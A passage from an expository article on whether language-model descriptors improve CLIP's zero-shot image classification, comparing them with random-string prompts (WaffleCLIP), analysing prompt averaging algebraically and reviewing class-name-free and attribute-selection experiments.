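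The most impressive gain, on EuroSAT, is much less convincing. Prompts that call a satellite image "a food" produce seven of the eight points that "land use" produces. On the bird dataset, "land use" and "food" do slightly better than "bird". Roth and colleagues acknowledge such odd cases but don't explain them. They also report that concepts raise the average similarity between ambiguous class names and the images of those classes by up to 13%. That alone would not guarantee higher accuracy, since the images' similarity to competing class names could rise as well.

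Concepts may also explain why the shared descriptors did well on Oxford Pets. With ViT-B/32, random strings score 85.7%, shared GPT-3 descriptors 87.0%, and random strings with the word "breed" 87.5%. The order is the same for the other two backbones. A descriptor written for a different breed presumably still mentions fur or ears, which would be enough to indicate that a boxer is an animal. In that case, the descriptors help by indicating the subject of the dataset, even when they are wrong about the class.

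### What a random control can show

If random text produces the same gain as descriptors, the gain is not evidence that CLIP uses features such as beaks and stripes. Roth and colleagues therefore recommend WaffleCLIP as a sanity check for any method that adds text from a language model.

The control does not show that the two kinds of text work in the same way. As a made-up example, suppose averaging over prompts adds 1.2 points with any text, accurate descriptors add another point, and wrong or overly generic descriptors subtract one. DCLIP and WaffleCLIP would then have equal averages even though CLIP responds strongly to descriptor content. The opposite results on textures and cars fit this account better than the idea that content has no effect. DCLIP also changes more of CLIP's individual answers than WaffleCLIP does, even on datasets where DCLIP is less accurate.

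Adding GPT-3 descriptors to WaffleCLIP with concepts raised average accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21% with ViT-B/32, and by about half a point with the other two backbones. Roth and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 58.57% to 60.21%, but that comparison adds the concepts at the same time. Using more random strings than the default number has little effect, so the extra half point or so probably comes from something specific to the descriptors. It could be the facts they contain, or it could be that natural phrases vary the prompt in more useful ways than random strings do.

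The control is also imperfectly matched, because WaffleCLIP uses 30 prompts per class and DCLIP uses at most about a dozen. The experiment with shared descriptors avoids this problem and leads to much the same conclusion.

*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) traces the ambiguity to the class name, which appears in every prompt. Because the prompts are all slight variations on the name, averaging over them could help regardless of what text is added. The paper proposes using the name in only one prompt and testing whether descriptors without it improve classification.

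### Has the result held up?

OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-3 that generated the original descriptors, so Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) reran the comparison in *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* with descriptors from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. They kept the other settings and used ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets. The plain template averaged 57.55%, WaffleCLIP 58.82% and DCLIP 59.05%, so WaffleCLIP's random strings still gave 85% of the gain from descriptors.

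The better language model did help, though. DCLIP beat WaffleCLIP on 10 of the 13 datasets, including flowers and cars, where it had trailed by about two points with GPT-3's descriptors. Its lead on birds grew from 0.1 points to 1.1. It trailed by 2.3 points on EuroSAT, and without that dataset its average lead would be 0.4 points instead of 0.2. This supports the idea that errors in GPT-3's lists had cancelled out part of the benefit of the accurate descriptors.

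Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4o how each class differs from the classes most similar to it. These descriptors averaged 59.97%, more than a percentage point above WaffleCLIP, and were ahead on 12 of the 13 datasets. However, Lee and colleagues chose the number of similar classes separately for each dataset, an advantage the random strings did not have. The result suggests that descriptor content can beat random strings when it concerns the distinctions CLIP gets wrong, but the margin is small.

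*AutoCLIP* (Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi, 2023) compares more encoders. Its method gives more weight to the prompts that best fit each image. The figures below are instead for a plain average of the prompts, calculated by subtracting the method's reported improvement over that average. The experiments used 100 prompts per class, and the GPT-3 descriptors seem to be the same for every class, as in the shared-descriptor experiment. Two of the encoders, DataComp and CoCa, are not OpenAI's. DataComp was trained on a more carefully filtered set of web images, and CoCa also learned to write captions.

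| Encoder | ImageNet: random strings | ImageNet: GPT-3 | ImageNet: hand-written | Seven datasets: random strings | Seven datasets: GPT-3 | Seven datasets: hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.8 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 |
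| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| CoCa ViT-L/14 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 75.1 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of text give accuracies within 0.2 points of each other for the two newer encoders. With all six encoders, random strings do worse than GPT-3's phrases on Oxford Pets, by 1.7 to 4.1 points, and better on ImageNet-R, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The experiment has no single-template baseline, so it can't show how much accuracy any of the three adds on the newer encoders.

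More recent evidence is indirect. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) still includes WaffleCLIP among its baselines. Gare and colleagues cite Roth and colleagues' result and attribute much of the gain from any descriptor method to averaging over prompts, but they did not run random strings themselves. Their figures fit that view. With ResNet-50, prompts combining the class name with ten attributes selected using ImageNet's training images scored 60.2%, while Roth and colleagues had obtained 60.1% from random strings. (The wording around the class names differed.)

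Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested hand-written templates on SigLIP 2, a 2025 image-and-text encoder from the same family as CLIP. On ImageNet, bare class names scored 83.4%, the best single template 84.5% and the average of seven templates 85.0%. Averaging still adds half a point over the best single template on this much stronger model. They also found that even "a origami {class name}", which scores only 79.9% alone, contributes to the average.

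One of their examples also suggests that irrelevant text can raise accuracy by matching labelling errors. For the class "polecat", the origami template reaches 84% accuracy and the next-best template 52%, although ImageNet contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images with that label are labelled correctly.

The length of the text does not seem to explain the gains. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested two pretrained encoders on CUB with a single prompt per class, so there was no averaging across prompts. The class name alone gave accuracies of 88.8% and 57.2%. Adding a concept lowered them to 87.9% and 55.9%, and adding a field-guide description as well lowered them to 84.8% and 50.1%. Longer prompts were therefore less accurate for both encoders, but without a comparison to descriptions of the wrong bird, it is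 unclear whether the length or the content lowered accuracy.

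## What does averaging over many prompts change in the classifier?

Random strings contain no facts about the classes, so their gain must come from how averaging changes the classifier. We can use algebra to narrow down what that change could be.

### One mean vector per class

Let $v$ be the image embedding and $u_{c,1}, \dots, u_{c,n}$ the embeddings of the $n$ prompts for class $c$, all of length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is their dot product, so the average score is

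$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} v^{\top}u_{c,k} \;=\; v^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_{c,k}\Big) \;=\; v^{\top} m_c$$

where $m_c$ is the mean of the class's text embeddings. Averaging 30 scores therefore gives the same result as comparing the image with one vector. DCLIP and WaffleCLIP have exactly the form of a classifier with one prompt per class, and only the class vectors differ.

As with a single prompt, the image embedding is unaffected and the boundary between two classes is linear. The classifier scores "hen" above "goose" when $v^{\top}(m_{\text{hen}} - m_{\text{goose}}) > 0$, so averaging can change only the boundary's orientation.

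*DEFTS* (2026), a paper on adapting CLIP with a few labelled images, offers indirect evidence that better wording mainly moves the class vectors to better positions. It compares bare class names, "a photo of a {class}" and hand-written templates, and finds that zero-shot accuracy rises steadily in that order. It also runs a test that keeps only the part of each image embedding that lies in the space spanned by the class text embeddings, then assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average image embedding. Accuracy on this test hardly depends on the wording, so the space separates the classes about equally well under all three wordings. The test did not include descriptors or random strings.

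### The length of the mean vector

The mean of several different unit vectors has a length below 1. Its squared length equals the average cosine between the class's prompt embeddings, including each prompt paired with itself, so a class with varied prompts has a shorter mean vector than a class with similar ones. Some methods rescale every mean vector to length 1, which divides the class's average score by the vector's original length.

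Rescaling the mean vectors to unit length can change the predicted class. Suppose "hen" and "goose" tie for an image with an average score of 0.285, and their mean vectors have lengths 0.95 and 0.90. Dividing by these lengths gives scores of 0.300 and 0.317, so "goose" wins. Its mean vector is shorter because its prompts are more varied.

Roth's published code for WaffleCLIP (2023) uses the plain average by default and offers rescaling as an option. The choice often matters little. Liao, Tsiligkaridis and Kulis (2023), in *Descriptor and Word Soups*, tried both with GPT-3's descriptors and a ViT-B/16 backbone. The plain average scored 68.6% on ImageNet and the rescaled version 68.2%. On ten other datasets, their mean scores were 65.4% and 65.6%, respectively. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) found a larger effect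 on two of four datasets, where averaging scores instead of embeddings lowered performance by 1 to 3 points, as much as descriptors usually add.

### Three parts of a text embedding

To see why the prompts' content might or might not matter, one can write the embedding of class name $c$ with descriptor $d$ as a sum:

$$u_{c,d} = \mu + a_c + b_d + r_{c,d}$$

The constant $\mu$ is the same for all prompts. The class part $a_c$ is what the prompts for one class have in common, and the descriptor part $b_d$ is what a descriptor adds to any class name. The interaction $r_{c,d}$ is whatever remains, such as the effect of one phrase on the other's meaning.

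Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied such sums for CLIP. They proved that, for a full grid of classes and descriptors, simple averages give the best fit, where $\mu$ is the mean of all embeddings, $a_c$ is the class mean minus $\mu$, and $b_d$ is the descriptor mean minus $\mu$. Their example of an interaction is "green house", where the noun influences the meaning of "green". When they added the separate parts for "green" and "house" and passed the sum to an image generator, "green" meant only the colour.

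They also measured object accuracy without the interactions on two datasets whose labels pair an attribute with an object. With a separate caption for every pair, a ViT-L/14 model named the right object in 47.8% of images on one dataset and 55.7% on the other. Removing the interactions raised the first figure to 50.8% and lowered the second only slightly, to 55.3%.

In the same experiment, once the interactions are removed, the vector for an object is the average of its embeddings over all attributes. This is a descriptor ensemble in which every class has the same descriptors. Averaging over these shared attributes gained 1.5 and 4.3 points over the single prompt "image of a [object]", which scored 49.3% and 51.0%. These gains are consistent with the shared-descriptor result for GPT-3's phrases.

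### Which parts affect the decision

If class $c$ has the list of descriptors $D(c)$, its average score for an image is

$$s(c,x) = v^{\top}\mu + v^{\top}a_c + \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} v^{\top}b_d + \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} v^{\top}r_{c,d}$$

The constant is the same for every class, so it never affects the decision. When all classes have the same list, as in WaffleCLIP, the descriptor term is also the same for every class and cancels. Random strings can then change the answer only through the interactions. Averaging over more strings makes the interactions smaller if they vary in direction.

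A small invented example shows how this helps. An image of a hen gets these scores from four prompts that both classes share:

| Prompt | "Hen" | "Goose" | Lead of "hen" | Descriptor part | Interaction for "hen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.27 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.005 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.27 | +0.01 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 | +0.010 | +0.005 |
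| **Mean** | **0.285** | **0.275** | **+0.01** | **0** | **0** |

The interactions for "goose" have the same size but the opposite sign. Prompt 1 alone gives the wrong answer because its interaction lowers the score for "hen" and raises the score for "goose". The other prompts offset this, so the means give the right answer even if no prompt describes a hen.

With class-specific descriptors, the descriptor term no longer cancels. It can reflect evidence about an attribute or a bias towards a context, and both enter the score in the same way. Suppose the hen is standing beside a pond and the goose's list includes "often seen near water". If the descriptor terms add 0.005 to "hen" and 0.020 to "goose", the scores become 0.290 and 0.295, and the classifier predicts "goose". If the hen's list instead mentions a red comb that is visible in the image, "hen" may gain 0.020 and "goose" 0.005, which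 would increase the hen's lead from 0.010 to 0.025.

The decomposition is only approximate, because CLIP's text encoder processes the whole prompt at once. The size of each part also depends on which prompts we average over. For instance, if every descriptor in the pool mentions an animal, the effect of that hint on how CLIP encodes "boxer" becomes part of $a_c$.

### Interactions are not small

Liao and colleagues gave every class the same descriptor and found large changes in predictions. Without interactions between the descriptor and the class name, the predictions would have stayed the same. On Oxford Pets, adding "which is a medium-sized, short-haired cat" to every breed, dogs included, raised accuracy from 88.4% to 91.4%. Adding "which is a boat with sails" lowered it to 81.5%.

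Their results for nonsense words also show part of a descriptor's effect cancelling out when classes are compared. On ImageNet, adding the words "soviet vbulletin inexpensive" raised the average cosine between an image and its correct class from 0.301 to 0.320, but it raised the average cosine with the wrong classes more, from 0.173 to 0.195. Accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.0%. Another random chain of words lowered it to 59.7%.

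Yet averaging 16 WaffleCLIP strings gave 68.1% on the same backbone. The comparison isn't exact because WaffleCLIP's strings have a slightly different format, but it suggests prompts that lower accuracy individually can still raise it when averaged.

Some shared texts also help on their own. Adding GPT-3's phrase "which can vary in size from small to large" to every class raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points. Liao and colleagues used labelled ImageNet images to search for such texts, building chains of words one word at a time. An ensemble of eight chains, such as "similar vary mention etc.", scored 69.2% on ImageNet, one point more than GPT-3's descriptors with the same rescaling. On ten other datasets it averaged 66.7%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-3's descriptors, but excluding EuroSAT reduces the lead from 1.1 points to about 0.4. The labelled images gave this method an advantage, but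 every class had the same words, so the gain can't come from facts about individual classes.

### Moving descriptors between classes

We can use the decomposition to predict what happens when descriptors move between classes. Roth and colleagues ran several experiments in which they moved GPT-3's descriptors this way. The table gives averages over the original eight datasets, then results for two of them.

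| Descriptors for each class | Average, ViT-B/32 | Average, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | CUB (birds), ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("A photo of a {class}.") | 57.34 | 67.34 | 62.01 | 51.28 |
| Its own list (DCLIP) | 58.56 | 69.14 | 63.12 | 52.47 |
| One random list, shared by all classes | 58.16 | 68.80 | 62.89 | 52.64 |
| A different random list for each class | 56.82 | 67.57 | 61.37 | 52.42 |
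| The same, with five times as many descriptors | 58.02 | 68.93 | 62.81 | 52.66 |
| Another class's list | 55.03 | 65.69 | 59.62 | 52.52 |
| Its own list with the words scrambled | 57.55 | 67.91 | 62.57 | 52.18 |

The most direct test of cancelling compares the two kinds of random list. Both draw the same number of descriptors from the same pool, but a shared list adds the same descriptor term to every class, while separate lists add a different one to each. If the shared term cancels, separate lists should do worse. They score 1.3 points lower on average with ViT-B/32 and 1.2 lower with ViT-L/14. On ImageNet the difference is 1.5 points, far more than the variation of about 0.2 between draws.

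Longer lists should reduce this penalty, because the average of a long random list is close to the average of the whole pool, whichever class the list belongs to. With five times as many descriptors, separate lists perform almost as well as the shared one.

Swapping whole lists between classes lowers accuracy the most. The descriptors in a swapped list all describe the same wrong class, whereas those in a random list describe many things, so their effects partly offset each other. With ViT-B/32, swapping reduces accuracy from 58.56% to 55.03%, well below the plain template.

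This result qualifies the comparison with random strings. A class's own list and a swapped list are equally coherent, so the 3.5-point difference between them comes from whether the text fits the class, which shows that descriptor content affects the classifier. But a class's own list scores only 0.4 points higher than a shared random one, perhaps because the descriptor term adds unhelpful biases along with useful evidence.

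Swapping descriptions between classes lowers accuracy most where a class can get the description of a different kind of thing. On ImageNet, where a hen may get the description of a church, accuracy falls by 3.2 to 3.5 points depending on the backbone. On textures it falls by 5.2 to 6.8 points. On CUB, where every list describes a bird, swapping changes accuracy by no more than 0.1 points with any of the three backbones, so there is no sign that the markings in GPT-3's lists help CLIP tell species apart. All the variants on CUB, whether their descriptions are right or wrong, are about a point better than the plain template.

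Even on ImageNet, the losses may not come from visual attributes. Roth and colleagues note that descriptions often contain keywords specific to the class. For example, "a large, stocky cat" names a category, and in a swapped list the word "cat" alone could bias the classifier towards cats.

Scrambling the words within each class's descriptor list keeps the vocabulary but removes the phrasing. It preserves half of DCLIP's gain on ImageNet but only a sixth of the average gain with ViT-B/32. On average, scrambled descriptors do worse than intact phrases unrelated to the class. The decomposition doesn't predict this because it treats each descriptor as a unit and doesn't account for word order.

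### Highest scores and random noise

Roth and colleagues also replaced the average of the descriptor scores with the highest score. Over 11 datasets with ViT-B/32, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the plain template's 55.01%. They argue that picking the best-fitting descriptor should have helped if the descriptors' content were useful, so the result suggests that the gain comes from averaging.

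That inference is too strong, because taking the maximum should lower accuracy whether or not CLIP responds to the attributes. The highest of several scores is often the one that an interaction happens to have inflated, so the maximum brings back the errors that averaging removes. It also discards evidence when several attributes are visible at once. On Oxford Pets, however, the maximum did better than the average (88.0% vs. 86.5%). Volkov and colleagues found the usual loss with hand-written templates on SigLIP 2, where choosing the class of the single nearest prompt did worse than averaging.

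Roth and colleagues also tested whether any random variation would improve accuracy. They added random noise to the finished text embeddings, rather than random text to the prompts, and used 30 noisy copies per class. Small amounts of noise gave the same accuracy as the plain template, larger amounts lowered it, and no amount raised it.

The decomposition explains this. Every noisy copy contains the same original embedding, including the interaction between that class name and "A photo of a", so averaging the copies removes the added noise and recovers that embedding. Changing the text makes the encoder process the class name in a new context, so the interaction varies too and can average out.

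The non-cancelling descriptor term may also explain why DCLIP changes more of CLIP's individual predictions than WaffleCLIP does, even where DCLIP is less accurate. The term shifts the classes relative to each other, which corrects some predictions and makes others wrong.

If so, mixing the two kinds of text might keep some of the evidence while weakening the biases. The result files that accompany Roth's code include such a mixture, without the added concepts. It replaces half of the random strings with GPT-3's descriptors, which roughly halves the weight of the descriptor term. Averaged over the eight datasets, the mixture scores 58.9% with ViT-B/32, 69.5% with ViT-L/14 and 55.1% with ResNet-50. It beats DCLIP by about 0.4 points on each backbone and WaffleCLIP by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The gains are small but consistent, although the mixture also uses more prompts than DCLIP.

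### Giving prompts different weights

Averaging helps only if the interactions offset each other, and a badly chosen pool can leave a systematic error. In *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, Allingham and colleagues pooled 247 templates that people had written for many different datasets. With a ViT-B/16 backbone, accuracy on Oxford Pets was 87.7% with the single template "A photo of {}." and 80.9% when averaging over the whole pool. Averaging also lowered accuracy on flowers by 3.2 points but raised it on EuroSAT by 6.8 points.

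They therefore looked for a way to weight the templates without labelled images. They first tried giving more weight to templates that match the images well. To score a template, they took each image's highest cosine similarity over all classes and averaged these values over the dataset. On ImageNet, this favoured templates such as "a example of a person practicing {}", which have little to do with most classes. They attribute this to how common words like "person" are in CLIP's training captions, and to how often people appear in test images whatever the class, for example in photographs of bowling alleys.

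In terms of the decomposition, this score mostly measures the descriptor part, which cancels when all classes share a template, so a template can match every image well without helping to separate the classes. Allingham and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each prompt's average similarity to a sample of web images and to the test images. They also gave the best templates most of the weight.

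With weighted templates, the classifier still has one vector per class, but that vector is now a weighted mean. Average accuracy over 16 datasets was 66.1% with equal weights, 67.4% with the corrected weights, and 67.7% when only the highest-scoring templates were kept. The template sets written by hand for each dataset averaged 67.3%. With selection, accuracy on Oxford Pets recovered to 88.7%.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CARPRT*, argue that template weights should also differ between classes, since "an aerial view of" suits an airport but not an apple. In a test on flowers, they used the true labels to estimate separate weights for each class, and accuracy rose on the classes they show. Volkov and colleagues found that choosing the best template for each ImageNet class would raise SigLIP 2's accuracy to 90.0%. That choice requires the labels, so no zero-shot method can count on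 that accuracy.

Dong and colleagues set template weights without labels. For each class, they give more weight to the templates that best match the images CLIP assigns to that class. They report higher accuracy than methods with shared weights, and prove that class-specific weights can express a wider range of classifiers, though that range also includes worse ones. With class-specific weights, the descriptor term no longer cancels, even if all classes have the same templates. If CLIP already labels most birds on lakes as ducks, a template that mentions water will match the images in that group, and the method could increase that template's weight for ducks. Their comparisons concern overall accuracy, so they did not test whether this happens.

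### A statistical theory of prompt ensembles

Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, treat the prompts for a class as random draws from a large population of possible texts. The average over the prompts is then an estimate of the population's mean vector, and it becomes more accurate as the number of draws grows. They compare the resulting classifier with the best possible prediction from the image and bound the difference by three kinds of error:

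- Prompt bias arises when the relation between texts and classes in the prompts differs from the relation in real captions.
- Residual dependence is what the image reveals about the class beyond anything its caption conveys.
- Estimation error comes from having a limited number of training pairs and prompts.

In one of the two analyses, the part of the squared error that comes from sampling prompts is proportional to $1/M$, where $M$ is the total number of prompts. Doubling $M$ halves that part but does not change the prompt bias or residual dependence. This is consistent with WaffleCLIP's accuracy levelling off after a modest number of strings.

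Mehta and Harchaoui tested averaging on three small CLIP models, with up to 50 times as many language-model sentences as earlier experiments. Accuracy levelled off at about 20 sentences per class for flowers and aircraft and about 60 for textures. On flowers, the single template "a photo of a {class}, a type of flower" often beat the sentences however many were used, so adding prompts doesn't make up for a kind of text that suits the task poorly. On textures, the sentences beat the standard templates by nearly 20 points in top-five accuracy on two of the models.

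Another experiment used real captions of ImageNet photographs as prompts, which should have no prompt bias. About ten captions per class were enough to beat 18 standard templates. With about 100, the advantage reached almost 15 points for a ResNet-50 model on one set of 50 classes. The models had much less training than OpenAI's, so the gains would probably be smaller on a stronger model.

The analysis with the $1/M$ rate is less useful for random strings, because it adds a penalty for prompts that differ from the captions in CLIP's training data, and those captions rarely contain strings like "jmhj, !J#m". The bound is therefore too loose to explain why WaffleCLIP works. A more direct explanation is that averaging cancels the descriptor part.

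Real captions work well as prompts, but a caption for a photograph of a duck may mention the lake, and the mean of such captions would include the lake to the extent that they mention it. Under this theory, such captions are still the ideal prompts, because the standard is accurate prediction on images like the test images. A prompt ensemble can therefore come closer to the ideal while relying more on unintended features such as the background.

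## How much do descriptors say once the class name is removed, and can better selection help?

Swapping descriptors between classes changes CLIP's accuracy, so their content has some effect. But every prompt in those experiments also included the class name. The class-name-free test removes it, so "Hen, which has a beak" becomes "has a beak". CLIP still picks the class whose descriptors match the image best on average. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

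### An early version with attributes chosen by people

*VL-Taboo* (Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2022) ran a test of this kind without a language model, using human-annotated attributes from two datasets: AWA2, with 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, and CUB, with 200 bird species and 312 attributes. The name-free prompts start with "a photo of an animal" or "a photo of a bird" and then list some attributes. The results below are for CLIP with ViT-B/32.

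| Text for each class | AWA2 (animals) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|
| Class name, no attributes | 92.3 | 51.4 |
| One attribute, no name | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Seven attributes, no name | 32.6 | 5.1 |
| 19 attributes, no name | 39.8 | – |
| Seven attributes, with perfect knowledge of the image's attributes | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Guessing | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The fifth row is for a hypothetical classifier that knows exactly which attributes each image has. With seven attributes, it would get 91% of the birds right, compared with 5% for CLIP. The attributes are accurate and nearly always enough to identify the bird, so bad descriptions can't explain that gap.

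The setup even favours CLIP. The prompt for the correct class lists attributes of the particular image, while the prompts for the other classes list attributes typical of those classes, so writing the prompts requires knowing the correct class. AWA2 has no annotations for single images, so Vogel and colleagues used CLIP to choose which of the animal's attributes fit each photograph. That probably explains how CLIP exceeds the supposed upper limit of 9.4% with one attribute. The 40% figure for AWA2 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

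### GPT-3's descriptors without the name

In July 2026, Gare and colleagues tested Menon and Vondrick's descriptors without the class name. With a ResNet-50 backbone, ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. They conclude that the descriptors supply "little visual evidence" and that the classifier relies on the class name.

Earlier papers found similar drops. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (2023) reports that removing class names on ImageNetV2 causes a loss of up to 40.5 points, about ten times the loss from removing or changing the adjectives. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) reports a significant drop on six datasets of similar-looking classes. The weakness may come partly from how CLIP was trained. *Grounding Descriptions in Images informs Zero-Shot Visual Recognition* (2024) describes a model also trained on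 descriptions of image regions, whose accuracy without class names is on average 6–7% higher than CLIP's.

An accuracy of 15.5% is still 155 times chance, so the descriptors contain information CLIP can use. Some of that information may come from category words, such as "cat" in the jaguar's list, rather than visual detail.

The test is also harder than the job descriptors do in DCLIP. If the name has already narrowed an image down to a hen or a goose, "a red comb" can distinguish the two, even if it would be very poor at picking one class out of a thousand. The 44-point fall shows that the name provides most of the accuracy, but not that the 4.2 points descriptors add to the bare name come from something other than their content. The evidence for that is the separate finding that random words add about as much.

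### Long compared with what?

Another objection is that removing the name changes what the descriptor means, which is why Menon and Vondrick put the name in every prompt. "Long tail" alone doesn't specify how long, so a low score for it is weak evidence of how "mouse, which has a long tail" would score. In the previous section's decomposition, the name-free test discards the interaction between name and descriptor, which could contain the useful information.

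*Follow-Up Differential Descriptions* (Esfandiarpoor and Bach, 2023) opens with a related point, that a sparrow's most distinguishing feature depends on which bird it is compared with. Brown feathers distinguish it from a goldfinch, but a wren is also brown, so telling those two apart requires the sparrow's conical bill.

The objection holds for some descriptors but can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Vogel and colleagues kept the words "a photo of a bird", so "long" could mean long for a bird, and CLIP still scored only 5% on CUB. Many CUB attributes, such as a crested head, aren't relative.

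Gare and colleagues also reject the idea that CLIP needs a class name to judge an attribute, because better-chosen attributes, each encoded as a bare phrase, reach 19.4% on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, since the selection would favour phrases that make sense alone. A better test would be to run GPT-3's lists with a broad category in place of the class name, such as "a bird with a long tail".

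### How a true description can mislead

Gare and colleagues blame the collapse on GPT-3 never seeing the images. In their example, it correctly describes strawberries as red, but the images are colourless drawings. On a drawing, the word "red" lowers the strawberry's score compared with classes whose descriptors don't mention colour. A zebra's "black and white stripes" might even fit the drawing better. When they used the drawings to choose the attributes, they got "heart-shaped" and "dotted", which remain true without colour.

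The mechanism is plausible, but their overall results don't clearly show it. From ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch, the name-free accuracy of GPT-3's descriptors falls from 15.5% to 9.6%, retaining 62%, while the accuracy of bare class names falls from 55.3% to 31.6%, retaining 57%. If wrong colours were a major problem for descriptors, they would probably lose a larger share of their accuracy than the names do.

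A second experiment shows more directly that colour can matter. Gare and colleagues collected web images of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable in unusual colours, such as yellow eggplants and purple lemons. With class names alone, CLIP's accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary photographs and 51.3% on the unusually coloured set, and it tended to confuse yellow eggplants with lemons. Adding "purple" to the eggplant description would be accurate for eggplants in general but would presumably make yellow ones harder for CLIP to classify. Gare and colleagues attribute the whole drop in accuracy to colour, but the new images also include drawings and artificially coloured objects, so some of the drop must come from style. Prompts with selected attributes raised accuracy on both sets by 4 to 5 points, leaving the gap as large as before.

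### Letting images choose the attributes

Their remedy is to keep a fixed pool of attributes and choose among them with labelled images:

1. Encode each attribute in the pool as a bare phrase, and compute its cosine similarity to every training image.
2. Train a linear classifier that predicts the class from these similarities.
3. For each class, keep the attributes to which the linear classifier gives the most weight.
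4. Assign a new image to the class whose attributes have the highest average similarity to it.

The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy without class names for two pools of descriptors. One holds GPT-3's descriptors, and the larger one combines VAW and LSA, two general collections of visual attributes. In the last two rows, each class keeps a much longer list of attributes, selected using 16 images per class, and those more characteristic of the class get more weight.

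| Attributes for each class | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's own list | 15.5 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 17.9 |
| Best five from GPT-3's pool | 19.4 | 17.0 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| Best five from the larger pool | 23.8 | 20.8 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 28.2 |
| Long weighted list, GPT-3's pool | 18.1 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 24.2 |
| Long weighted list, larger pool | 45.5 | 37.5 | 19.4 | 14.4 | 37.3 |

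The second row is the cleanest comparison because its phrases come from the same pool as the first row's. Choosing them with images adds 3.9 points. So GPT-3 had written more useful phrases than its lists suggest, but had attached many of them to the wrong classes or to too few classes.

In Gare and colleagues' own results, the larger pool adds 4.4 points with five attributes per class, slightly more than selection did, and 27.5 points with long lists. These results don't support their further claim that selection, not vocabulary, makes attributes informative.

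The selection also used only ImageNet's training photographs, where strawberries are red, as GPT-3 describes them, so the results on drawings don't test the strawberry argument. On ImageNet-Sketch, the long list from GPT-3's pool does worse than the list GPT-3 wrote without seeing any image.

The paper also doesn't fully explain the long lists. It says each class keeps its full ranked list of attributes. If each list contained the whole pool, then without the weights all classes would get the same score on any given image, yet the unweighted version reaches 45.3%. The lists must leave out some attributes for each class, but it isn't clear which.

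A larger issue is how much the labelled images contribute. The 45.5% result used 16 for each of 1,000 classes, while a zero-shot classifier uses none. The natural comparison is a linear classifier trained on the same number of image embeddings without text. Gare and colleagues report its accuracy elsewhere in the paper.

| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
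| Selected attributes, no class name | 23.2 | 30.6 | 37.2 | 42.6 | 45.5 |
| Linear classifier on image embeddings | 24.5 | 35.1 | 44.6 | 52.3 | 57.1 |

The classifier without text performs best in every column. The attributes have the advantage of being readable, but the labelled images alone would be enough to reach 45.5%.

The attributes might not need to mean anything. In an appendix, Gare and colleagues describe each image by its similarities to 1,024 texts and train a linear classifier on those similarities, using all of ImageNet's training images. The classifier scores 71.1% with real attributes and 65.4% with random strings, compared with 73.1% when trained on the image embedding itself. A random string is still a direction in the embedding space, and with enough directions and labels, a classifier can recover most of what the image embedding contains. The 5.7-point difference between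 real attributes and random strings suggests that meaning helps. Gare and colleagues didn't run random strings through the name-free test, so we don't know how much of the 45.5% depends on meaning.

### One prompt with the name, the rest without

The test that Ma and colleagues proposed, with the class name in only one prompt, is closer to how descriptors would be useful. That prompt might be "An image of apple pie", and the other texts are bare descriptions, such as "crispy brown crust". For a class with $m$ descriptions, the score is, up to a constant factor,

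$$s(c,x) = w\,\phi(n_c,x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d,x)$$

where $n_c$ is the prompt with the name, $\phi$ is CLIP's similarity and $w$ is the weight on the name. At $w = 0$ only the descriptions count. As $w$ grows, the result approaches that of the name alone.

They choose the descriptions separately for each test image:

1. For every class and every description in a pool, compute the average similarity between the description and the class's labelled training images. This step happens once.
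2. For a test image, use the class names to find the three most likely classes.
3. For each of the three, look for descriptions that fit its training images better than those of the other two, and keep the five with the largest average lead.
4. Score the test image on these descriptions and the name, and choose among the three classes.

In this made-up example, the three candidates are a hen, a goose and a duck.

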